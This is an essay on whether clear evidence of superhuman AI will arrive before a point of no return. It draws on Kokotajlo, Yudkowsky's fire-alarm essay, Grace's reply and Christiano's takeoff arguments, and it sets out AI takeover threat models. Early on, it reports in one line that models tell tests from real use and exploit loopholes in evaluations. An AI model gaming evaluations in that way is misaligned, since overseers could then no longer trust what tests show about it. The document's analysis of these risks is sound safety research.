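# Whether clear evidence of superhuman AI arrives before the point of no return

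## What the question asks

The question is whether people will have clear evidence of superhuman AI while they can still change what follows. Superhuman AI here means AI that clearly outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field. Many of the largest AI organisations now have a goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, within the next decade. Some of their researchers expect AI to keep improving after that until it is superhuman. People who worry about this think such systems could escape human control and do harm on the largest scale, while sceptics think that the danger is remote or that such systems are impossible. Evidence could settle much of this dispute, but it would help only if it came early enough.

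Governments already face this problem in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave their people exposed.

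The timing problem fits in one line. Let E be the date on which clear evidence arrives, where "clear" means strong enough that informed people who disagreed beforehand come to agree. Let R be the time a response takes, such as passing a law or finishing a piece of safety research. Let P be the point of no return, after which people can no longer much reduce the risk. Evidence helps only if

E + R < P

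or, put differently, if the lead time P − E is longer than R. Evidence that arrives a year before the point of no return is useless to a government that needs three years to respond, though a company that needs a month could still use it.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. If an asteroid is on course for Earth, the critical date is the last day on which people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food, rather than the day of impact. Ord had also been surprised to learn that the deflection methods under study do not work on asteroids ten kilometres across, which have about a thousand times the mass of those one kilometre across. R for deflecting one that large is therefore infinite until somebody invents a better method, however early astronomers spot it. AI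 raises the same worry because it may be that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman system pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem.

### The point of no return

The definition of P comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he argued that planners should care about the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before machines hold political power, and he gave three examples of how this could happen.

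In one scenario, the point of no return arrives while a developer still has its superhuman general system contained. Nobody knows how to align the system, rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. The rivals' systems might need years to take over the world, but people can no longer change the outcome.

Another scenario involves no superhuman general system. Weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy and begin to speed up its growth. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and so much money depends on them that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

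In the last example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public life so tribal that either nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously, or the people who worried about it have stopped thinking clearly.

The inequality fails for a different reason in each case. The developer of the contained system has ample evidence but lacks time to respond. In the economy full of weak AIs, R grows every year as opposition hardens, and there is no superhuman system to serve as evidence. Where persuasion tools have ruined public debate, E may never arrive, because clear evidence requires people who can still change each other's minds.

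Kokotajlo cited Ord in support, who had said in the same interview that people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it". Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe reflects this, since the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come centuries later, as they might with climate change.

A single date is a simplification. Kokotajlo allowed that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, or that the loss might already have begun. P is then the time when influence falls below some level that people care about. That time also depends on whose influence is measured. A government that can switch off data centres keeps its chance to act for longer than a researcher who can only publish journal articles. People may recognise P only afterwards, which would prevent them from planning to act just before it. In the economy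 full of weak AIs, for example, each year looks much like the one before, with slightly more money at stake and slightly firmer resistance.

How long the lead time lasts depends on how fast AI improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied AI that helps to build better AI, writing its capability as A and the speed of improvement as a function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb from one level to another is then the sum of 1/f(A) over all the levels between. Suppose, as a rough model, that evidence becomes clear at capability a and that the point of no return comes at capability b. The lead time is

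P − E = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from a to b

With ordinary exponential growth, where f(A) = kA, the lead time is ln(b/a)/k. If b is four times a and capability doubles every year, people have two years. If AI takes over much of the research and the doubling time falls to three months, they have six months. R does not shrink to match, because it consists largely of meetings, votes and experiments that run at human speed. Ord says such an acceleration would probably outrun society's ability to understand and respond, among other things. b can also be smaller than a, which makes the lead time negative and means the chance to act has gone before the evidence is clear. Kokotajlo's examples of the weak AIs and the persuasion tools are both cases of this.

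### Who has the evidence

E has no single value either, because different people learn at different times that a system is superhuman. A few developers may know first, and most experts may accept it later. Later still, it may become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Developers usually see a new system's abilities first, and Bengio and colleagues point out that they have incentives to withhold important information. Developers may also miss a dangerous ability before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Expert agreement takes longer, since outsiders need access to the system, or at least to its results, and sceptics need answers to their objections. "Clear evidence" in the sense above means roughly this level of expert agreement.

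Common knowledge matters because of competition. A company convinced of the danger may still not slow down if it thinks its rivals are unconvinced. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not achieve very much. A company can delay its own release based on what it alone knows, but a law needs the support of legislators, who will ask the experts, and a treaty needs each government to believe that the others take the danger seriously too. Laws and treaties would probably do the most, but they have the latest E and the longest R.

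### What the evidence has to show

People who ask for evidence of superhuman AI may want evidence of different facts. AI has clearly been superhuman in some fields since 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the best program at 3643 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, against a human record of 2882, and so gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8 per cent against the strongest human player of all time. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the most capable scientists. The examples from 2026 are much closer to the work AI researchers do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's results a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers,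 and the rewriting of a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that AI is superhuman in general. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", strong on some very hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, so success on any one task does not show that a system is superhuman in general. Researchers also use different thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes as its reference point a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for something more capable than large organisations of people. AI might pass the lower threshold years before the higher one, and someone waiting for the higher one would keep waiting in the meantime.

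The question also concerns how much further AI can go. An intelligence ceiling is a limit beyond which more intelligence either cannot be built or brings little extra power. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues from evolution that natural intelligence has hard ceilings, because the stability of groups holds most animals at a low level and human intelligence needed language, a one-in-a-billion event. These limits on what natural selection produces give little reason to expect that engineers with data centres must stop at the same level.

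The argument that extra intelligence would bring little power is harder to dismiss. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that reasoning ability has diminishing returns in the real world because reliable information is scarce. No system, however intelligent, could predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the data. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* distinguishes two reasons why a machine might not do a task much better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, as may be true of predicting what a human brain will do.

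Such ceilings surely exist, but they apply to particular tasks, and a system could be dangerous without exceeding any of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* itself acknowledges that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding and theorem proving, and much of AI research is coding.

On the other side, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that there is no "human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving once it equals the most capable people. Its reasons are that superhuman systems already exist, that AI is moving from specialised systems towards general ones, and that it found no principled argument for progress stopping at parity. It calls the last reason "somewhat anecdotal", which seems fair. A better reason is that several superhuman systems work quite differently from human minds, so there is no obvious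 reason for human limits to apply to them.

People probably couldn't see a ceiling on AI capability coming from far away by watching the trend. Ord notes that growth can follow an explosive curve closely until it nears an upper bound, and gives the textbook equation for a process that levels off at height K, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K). At a hundredth of the ceiling, growth is 1 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference that no measure of AI capability could detect. At a tenth it is 10 per cent slower, and at half, 50 per cent. A smooth upward trend therefore fits a ceiling just above human level about as well as it fits one a thousand times higher, until AI is fairly close to the lower of the two.

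### Why the ceiling decides the price of waiting

If AI stalls near human level, waiting for better evidence does little harm. People would have years to study systems about as capable as themselves, and early precautions would look like wasted effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that many of its own plans would be much less necessary if progress slowed to a crawl.

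If AI does not stall, waiting for clear evidence may be fatal. Most technologies become safe through what the same paper calls "observe and mitigate", where developers release a product in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. This approach fails when a single incident could severely harm humanity as a whole. Manhattan Project physicists, for example, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by calculation before testing a bomb.

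Waiting would carry risks even if AI capabilities levelled off near human ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best systems did not improve. Enormous numbers of AIs with roughly human ability could then run cheaply enough to become entrenched in the economy, much as Kokotajlo's weak AIs do.

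There are three views on whether E + R < P will hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in a 2017 essay about fire alarms that no clear sign will come in time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI will improve gradually, and people who agree with him expect ample warning. Kokotajlo doubts that economic growth will provide the warning, and thinks the chance to act may pass early even if progress is gradual.

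## The view that no clear sign will come in time

Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" appeared in October 2017, according to MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the non-profit where he works on the alignment problem. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far off for anyone to work usefully on its safety yet. He pointed out that this position implies a plan to wait for some event that shows AGI is near and start then, but he thinks no such event will come.

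He also thinks waiting would be a poor plan even if everyone knew that AGI was decades away. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Anyone who sincerely believed that preparations should begin later could produce a timetable of what to do and when, counted back from the landing. Someone without a timetable is probably putting the work off. A plan to wait requires an estimate of R in the inequality E + R < P, and most people who say "later" have never made one.

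### The smoke experiment

The idea of the fire alarm comes from a social psychology experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). Students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Some were alone, some sat in groups of three, none of whom knew what was going on, and others sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

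Seventy-five per cent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who were with two passive actors. When three real students were together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. If each student had a 75 per cent chance of reporting and ignored the others, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³, or 98 per cent, of groups. The 38 per cent figure implies that each student's chance fell to about 15 per cent, so real companions held people back nearly as much as the actors did. Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

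Eight groups is a small sample, but the wider finding, that people are less likely to step in when others are present, is well supported. Stalder (2008) cites a 1981 review of more than 50 studies that upheld it, and says nothing since had changed the conclusion. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis of research up to 2010, found that the effect is weaker when the other bystanders are real participants rather than passive actors, and that it can disappear in certain dangerous emergencies.

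Yudkowsky attributes the result to what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react. Because the others are doing the same, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge that acting is socially safe. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thinks smoke coming from under a door is much stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and he could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a fire.

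If this is right, people are mistaken when they think they hold back because they are unsure whether there is a fire. If that were the reason, they would hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke, which is stronger evidence of fire. Yudkowsky proposes a test for the same mistake about AI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. The test is to imagine that everyone else on Earth has the same estimate and agrees on the right policy for it. If acting now then seems much easier, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding them back.

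His earlier essay *Bystander Apathy* gives another cause of inaction, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will act first and bear the burden. The 2017 essay leaves this out. An alarm would not fix it, because people can all know about a danger, and know that the others know, and still each wait for someone else to deal with it. AI companies that would each like their rivals to slow down first are in roughly this position.

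### Flight, fission and forecasts

Much of the essay argues that no sign will be strong enough to overcome people's reluctance to look foolish, because even experts rarely know when a technology is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work were even more surprised. Some prominent intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines on Hiroshima.

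Yudkowsky does not say that "fifty years" always means two. His point is that scientists have the same experience, of not seeing how to do the thing, when it is fifty years off and when it is two years off. What they say therefore carries little information. In the language of probability,

odds that it is near, after hearing "decades" = odds before × P("decades" if near) / P("decades" if far)

Suppose experts say "decades" 95 per cent of the time when a technology is far off and 80 per cent of the time when it is near. Someone who began with a 20 per cent chance that it was near should lower this only to about 17 per cent. (The figures are invented, but any two that are close together give much the same result.)

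Two striking cases cannot show how often inventors misjudge their own field, and forecasts about AI seem to have erred the other way, by predicting it too early. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a MetaFilter thread about Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter objected that AI had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks technologies usually arrive ahead of forecasts. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's argument, because forecasts that miss in both directions are no better as warnings.

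His argument doesn't require the experts to be foolish. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still correctly estimated at 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. If AGI depends on insights that arrive more or less at random, sensible researchers could go on expecting a long wait until the day AGI arrives. A long expected wait should not reassure anyone, since the chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is always 23 per cent. Fermi also gave a chain reaction a one-in-ten chance, which is high for something that might decide a war.

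Yudkowsky also argues that the arrival date of a technology depends on the people who know the most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was decades away, because by then he could see how to build it. A physicist outside the project could have kept saying "fifty years" even while the reactor was running. Yudkowsky thinks there is a substantial probability that AI will go the same way, with outsiders seeing little until the equivalent of Hiroshima. One reader correctly replied that the lack of any sign of a secret project is still evidence against one, though only weak evidence.

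Judging how far off AGI is by how hard the work is now can also mislead people, because tools improve. Yudkowsky noticed that heads of AI laboratories, when explaining why AGI was far off, often described how laborious their work was. Ernest Rutherford similarly dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists had to split atoms by bombarding them a few at a time. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single current graduate student to match, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But a researcher's own job never gets easier, because nobody pays a high salary for what a student can do in a week, so anyone waiting for the work to feel easy would wait until AGI was finished.

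He suspects that most confident statements about AGI don't come from any model of progress. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60 per cent of these right. A paper submitted within 44 days reported up to 70 per cent.

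The question was slightly unfair because it asked for the exact limit of what was possible, where any careful person would hesitate. Someone can be unsure about dishwashers and still be quite sure that AGI will take more than two years. But the panel had been talking about decades, and if they couldn't say where the limit would be in two years, they had little basis for confidence about where it would be in twenty.

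The survey evidence supports Yudkowsky better than the anecdote does. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would overtake people, and 352 replied. Most answered a question about when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance within 45 years. A smaller group was asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave that a 50 per cent chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky's essay gives the figures as 44 and 121.) Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later.

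Yudkowsky attributes the gap to a social sense of which answer sounds right. Some readers preferred a more ordinary explanation, that people asked about occupations may have pushed the final date out to stay consistent with their earlier answers. They had first given dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they expected machines to take over especially late. If this explanation is right, they weren't trying to sound sober, but their answers still depended more on the questionnaire than on any worked-out view of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the gap persisted in the 2023 survey, in which researchers put the two dates at 2047 and 2116.

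The 2017 paper also found that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America, while seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts reflected knowledge of the technology, experience should matter more than where someone went to university. Grace and colleagues defend forecasting on the grounds that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, and that the average of many predictions usually beats a random individual's. These points support forecasts of measurable quantities more than forecasts of AGI, because nobody knows what level of any measured quantity AGI requires.

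### Why an impressive feat settles little

Yudkowsky argues that watching what AI systems do won't make up for poor forecasts, because the first impressive feats are a biased sample. People are unsure how much general intelligence a task needs and how far a machine can get by on tricks. The tasks machines master first will tend to be the ones where people most overestimated the intelligence required. Enthusiasts complain that sceptics stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. Yudkowsky thinks the sceptics have a point, although he is not sceptical about AGI himself.

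Suppose people think each of ten tasks needs 100 units of general ability, when the true requirements are 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190. Their estimate is right on average. But AI can do the first task once it has 10 units, and anyone who still thinks that task needs 100 will credit AI with ten times the ability it has.

Some people had thought that a machine would have to make progress towards AGI before it could win the world chess championship. When Deep Blue won in 1997, its methods were of little use for anything except chess, so people mostly concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than they had supposed. In 2016 and 2017, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat leading professionals at the board game Go. To Yudkowsky, it seemed to apply fairly general methods to one game, and he concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected and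 that human learning was easier to match. But he could not show that a computer Go champion means AGI within ten years, because that would require observing the history of a thousand Earths. People could still say that Go, like chess, had turned out to be easy.

The selection argument is a good reason to discount the first few surprising feats, but it becomes a poor one as feats accumulate, which Yudkowsky does not discuss. In the example above, by the time AI can do the sixth task it must have at least 110 units, so the face-value estimate of 100 is no longer too high. A sceptic can explain away chess, and perhaps Go, as easier than they looked. Doing the same for mathematics, programming, translation and conversation requires believing that people overestimated the difficulty of nearly everything.

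### What the essay claims

Yudkowsky expects some evidence that AGI is close, though the essay's title suggests there will be none. He claims that this evidence will always be arguable, and that no sign short of a running AGI will make its approach common knowledge. He applies this to signs that appear ten, five or two years ahead. He does not claim that AGI is near, and he admits he cannot predict how events will go. He allows that striking results might come so fast near the end that people feel able to say AGI is ten or fifteen years off. Even then, he would expect eminent researchers to disagree on the grounds that no AI was yet writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation, both of which AI systems now do.

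Some of those researchers had, in effect, already said publicly what would convince them that AGI was imminent. They would believe it once they could see how to build AGI with the tools they had, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once an AI seemed impressively intelligent in ways they could not explain. Yudkowsky thinks these conditions will be met only when AGI has more or less arrived.

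Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure" for institutions. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text. He expects the country to keep failing even after thieves expose a hundred million of the passwords, because a country able to respond well to the theft would have been able to see the problem beforehand. He argues that a system with such a bad and obvious failure has many faults, and a shock does not repair them all at once. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later made a related argument about accidents caused by AI.

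He had seen something similar on a small scale when MIRI was short of money. People who donated one year tended to donate the next, while people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advises anyone who means to eventually work on AI safety to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, and to publish it even if it is bad, so that they are at least not practising delay. The passage MIRI chose for its newsletter says that people who wait for certainty will wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

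### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, first author of the 2017 survey, answered the essay at length on the website of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace (2021) agrees with about half of it and has no firm view on whether AI will produce the kind of alarm Yudkowsky describes. She objects that such alarms hardly exist for any danger, including fire, and that people escape anyway.

Grace begins with evidence of how people respond to real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang while the room filled with smoke, and the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a fire warden's vest told them to go. When fire broke out in a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. Witnesses described diners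 there who wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarms. Grace also collected about a month's worth of posts from people ignoring alarms in airports, hospitals and dormitories.

Some of this evidence is weak. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, some of the ignored alarms may have been drills, and *The Bystander-Effect* found that passive actors hold people back more than real companions do. But she only needs to show that alarms often fail, and the evidence is good enough for that. It also creates a problem for the theory of common knowledge. Common knowledge requires that someone who hears an alarm can be sure everybody else now thinks it is fine to leave. Someone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms can't be sure of this, so even occasional failures tend to undermine common knowledge.

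Grace thinks that fire alarms, when they work, do so in several more modest ways. They wake people who are asleep and alert those in another part of the building. They give people something to point to besides their own nerves. They make staying unpleasant, through noise or because the university police will insist that people leave, so leaving no longer looks like fear. They can also trigger an evacuation policy that a manager wrote months earlier, with no embarrassment to overcome. Most of these effects come in degrees, and none requires everyone to change their mind at once. For example, a worried researcher who can point to what a particular model does is already better placed than one who can only say that AI seems frightening.

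In Grace's account, concern usually grows through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and the group moves towards alarm or reassurance. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. The first person to leave makes it easier for the next, and eventually those outside form a group in which being worried is normal. Yudkowsky describes people as stuck in the same uncertainty until AGI arrives, whereas Grace expects the evidence and discussion to keep developing, so that each person chooses when to act.

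She offers historical cases in which she knows of no decisive alarm and yet finds plenty of caution:

- A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference on its risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end.
- On the ozone layer, the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported the danger, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. A smaller group had raised the concern first.
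- Climate change has had many events that somebody called an alarm, but no single one that settled the matter.
- COVID-19 brought waves of caution and relaxation, and people judged each other harshly in both directions.
- Hiroshima comes closest to an alarm for nuclear weapons. Even so, Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.
- In AI, the median machine-learning researcher already gave about a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

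The last case is weaker than she suggests, since giving a danger a 5 per cent chance is not the same as treating it as serious. In the 2016 survey, 48 per cent of researchers wanted society to prioritise research on AI's risks more than it did, and 12 per cent wanted less. Many researchers were therefore concerned without an alarm, though they were not yet a majority.

Grace also doubts that fear of looking afraid explains why people in groups are slow to react. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, people who overheard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others could not see what they did. In the smoke experiment, students who stayed put said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. They thought it was steam or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.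 Groups might also be right to stay calmer than individuals, because they have more opinions to draw on. Grace thinks people hesitate to do almost anything conspicuous in company, such as correcting a professor's equation or dancing first, and she calls someone in this state "groupstruck". She still suspects that, on balance, social pressure discourages caution.

She therefore proposes practical remedies, which Yudkowsky's essay mostly lacks. People can discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in a large group, and they can write down in advance what would make them act. Institutions can let people far from the emergency set the policy, and can appoint someone, like a fire warden, with authority to halt an AI project. If an alarm matters, people can build one by choosing a measurable threshold, agreeing beforehand what should happen when AI crosses it, and persuading an organization with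 authority to back it.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made one such attempt, proposing "canaries", developments that would warn of approaching human-level AI as canaries once warned miners of gas. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that they would help only if ample time passed between the canaries collapsing and AGI. Yudkowsky had already complained in 2017 that nobody who proposed an alarm had argued convincingly for how much time it would leave, or for what work should start only then. The designers of an alarm can decide in advance what counts as the signal and who must respond, but they still have to guess P.

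### COVID-19, Challenger and Chernobyl

Some readers accepted Grace's point that most dangers come without natural alarms, and believed Yudkowsky would accept it too. But they worried that people handle most dangers badly as a result. They doubted that gradual discussion works as well as Grace suggests, citing the severity of COVID-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters of 1986, and continued global warming.

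These cases weaken the optimistic reading of Grace's essay, but they don't refute the essay itself, because she had said that the usual process looks unhealthy and might not be able to handle AI. Grace listed dangers that aroused concern and her critics listed disasters, so neither list shows how often early concern leads to adequate action. Measuring that would require collecting dangers without knowing how they turned out, which nobody in this exchange did.

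Concern about a danger doesn't always lead to an effective response. Climate change has caused widespread concern and decades of argument, but the warming continues. During COVID-19, people disagreed about how much caution was reasonable even after large numbers of deaths. Both cases suggest that responding can take a long time even when the evidence is good. The response to ozone depletion went better, and one plausible reason is that banning a class of chemicals cost far less than giving up fossil fuels would. Slowing AI would probably be expensive for the leading companies and countries, which makes climate change the more worrying comparison.

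Challenger and Chernobyl concern a different part of the problem, which is whether decision-makers act on the evidence they have. Some of Challenger's engineers argued against the launch the night before because they feared the cold would stop the rocket seals from working. They had evidence, but the people who made the decision did not act on it. An engineer with the power to stop the launch would have helped, while a public alarm about shuttles in general might not have. Such an engineer would be similar to Grace's fire warden, so the critics' own example supports one of her remedies.

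### What survives of the essay

If Grace is right about alarms, the essay no longer explains why people fail to act. The public would not be waiting for an alarm, and individuals who speak early could shift opinion without one. Yudkowsky's own examples partly support this. He credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a tweet about it by Elon Musk with making the subject easier to discuss, before any AGI existed. The law of continued failure also looks more like a tendency than a law, since governments acted on ozone after years of doing nothing.

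His arguments about evidence do not depend on the psychology of alarms. Experts could still say AGI is decades away when it is only a few years away, for the same reasons Wright and Fermi were wrong, and outsiders could still know less than the leading developers. Skeptics could still respond to a single spectacular feat by saying the task was easier than it looked. These arguments do not show that the evidence as a whole must stay ambiguous, and the selection argument fails when there are many feats across many fields. But they are enough to reject the plan the essay opposes, which is to do nothing until some unspecified event shows that it is time to act.

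Grace accepts that much but disagrees about what to do next. She thinks someone who had judged that AI deserved no action should not change their mind merely because they learn there will be no alarm. They should keep watching the evidence and correct for the likelihood that being around other people makes them too relaxed. This seems right as far as it goes. The lack of an alarm is not evidence about how probable the danger is, so it cannot by itself justify acting. It does remove one excuse for delay, because people waiting to be told when a decision becomes urgent have no reason to expect that anyone will tell them.

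Yudkowsky still has the stronger argument on timing. Grace's process of evidence, argument and early speakers can work without common knowledge, but it takes years, and her cases do not show that it finishes before the point of no return. In a footnote, she writes that she is more worried about AI than average and suspects that the coordinated time to act will come too late. So they disagree less about whether E + R < P holds than about whether it fails because people do nothing or because they act too slowly.

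The essay's reasoning also has a gap. Yudkowsky says that no alarm will ring before an AGI is running, which leaves open that AGI's arrival could itself be the alarm. Whether that would be too late depends on how long after AGI the point of no return comes, and the essay does not argue that this interval is short. Several readers noticed this, and his defenders pointed to his arguments elsewhere that AI would go quickly from human level to far beyond it. One reader gave a simpler reason to expect this. If general intelligence needs three abilities and machines reach human level in them one after another, then by the time they match people in the last, they will have been improving at the other two for years, so the first AGI would already be superhuman in most respects. This argument makes a short interval more likely but does not establish it. If the interval turned out to be long, Yudkowsky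 could be right that there is no fire alarm for AGI, and people could still have time to act after AGI arrived.

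## The view that gradual progress gives ample warning

Yudkowsky found no warning that would come before AGI, but Paul Christiano expects one. He thinks weaker AI systems will already have changed the world so much that few people could miss what is coming. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center. He made this case in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

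Christiano starts from how people usually develop technology. A slightly worse version of a product is easier to make than the product itself. If many people want the product, and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make the worse version first. So a slightly less capable AI will come before an extremely capable one. Christiano thinks the less capable system would add almost as much to economic growth and military power as the extremely capable one, which would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

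Christiano thinks history mostly supports expecting gradual progress, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Physicists had specific reasons to expect that jump, and he said he would be fairly persuaded if anyone had equally strong arguments for a jump in AI.

In the scenario Christiano called a slow takeoff, he expects AI to have large effects earlier than his opponents do. They imagine a world that looks much like 2018 until one project suddenly pulls ahead of everyone else. Some readers misunderstood the name to mean that robots would gradually enter daily life over decades while institutions adapted. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

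### The output test

Christiano made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles in two. Output that doubles in T years grows by an average of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so it grows by 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent.

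The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would pass the test, because an economy that doubled in 2040 would also have at least doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040, unless it had been shrinking. AI Impacts generalized the condition, requiring a doubling in n years to follow a completed doubling in 4n years or less, and set out to check it against estimates of past world output.

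Christiano predicts that output will double over four years before it starts to double in one, but this guarantees less warning than it seems to. Suppose output grows by 4, 6, 20 and 52 per cent in successive years. It would double in four years, but the first two would look like an ordinary boom, so people would have only about two years of obviously strange growth before the one-year doubling could start.

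Christiano expected it to take years, rather than months or decades, to go from AI that could bring growth of 50 per cent a year to AI that could bring 100 per cent. In that time AI's importance would become obvious, researchers could try out different approaches to safety, and policymakers could respond. But he added that the whole process would take only a few years in a fast-changing world, so "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". Many people who cite him for reassurance leave out this warning. In terms of the inequality E + R < P, he argued that E comes early, but not that R is short.

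### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument against him came from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of human ones, and they have no technology to speak of, while humans have built nuclear reactors. If a modest change to a brain did that, a modest change to an AI might do something similar. Alexander worked out how fast this would be. The step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. (He calls the comparison very forced, and it is.)

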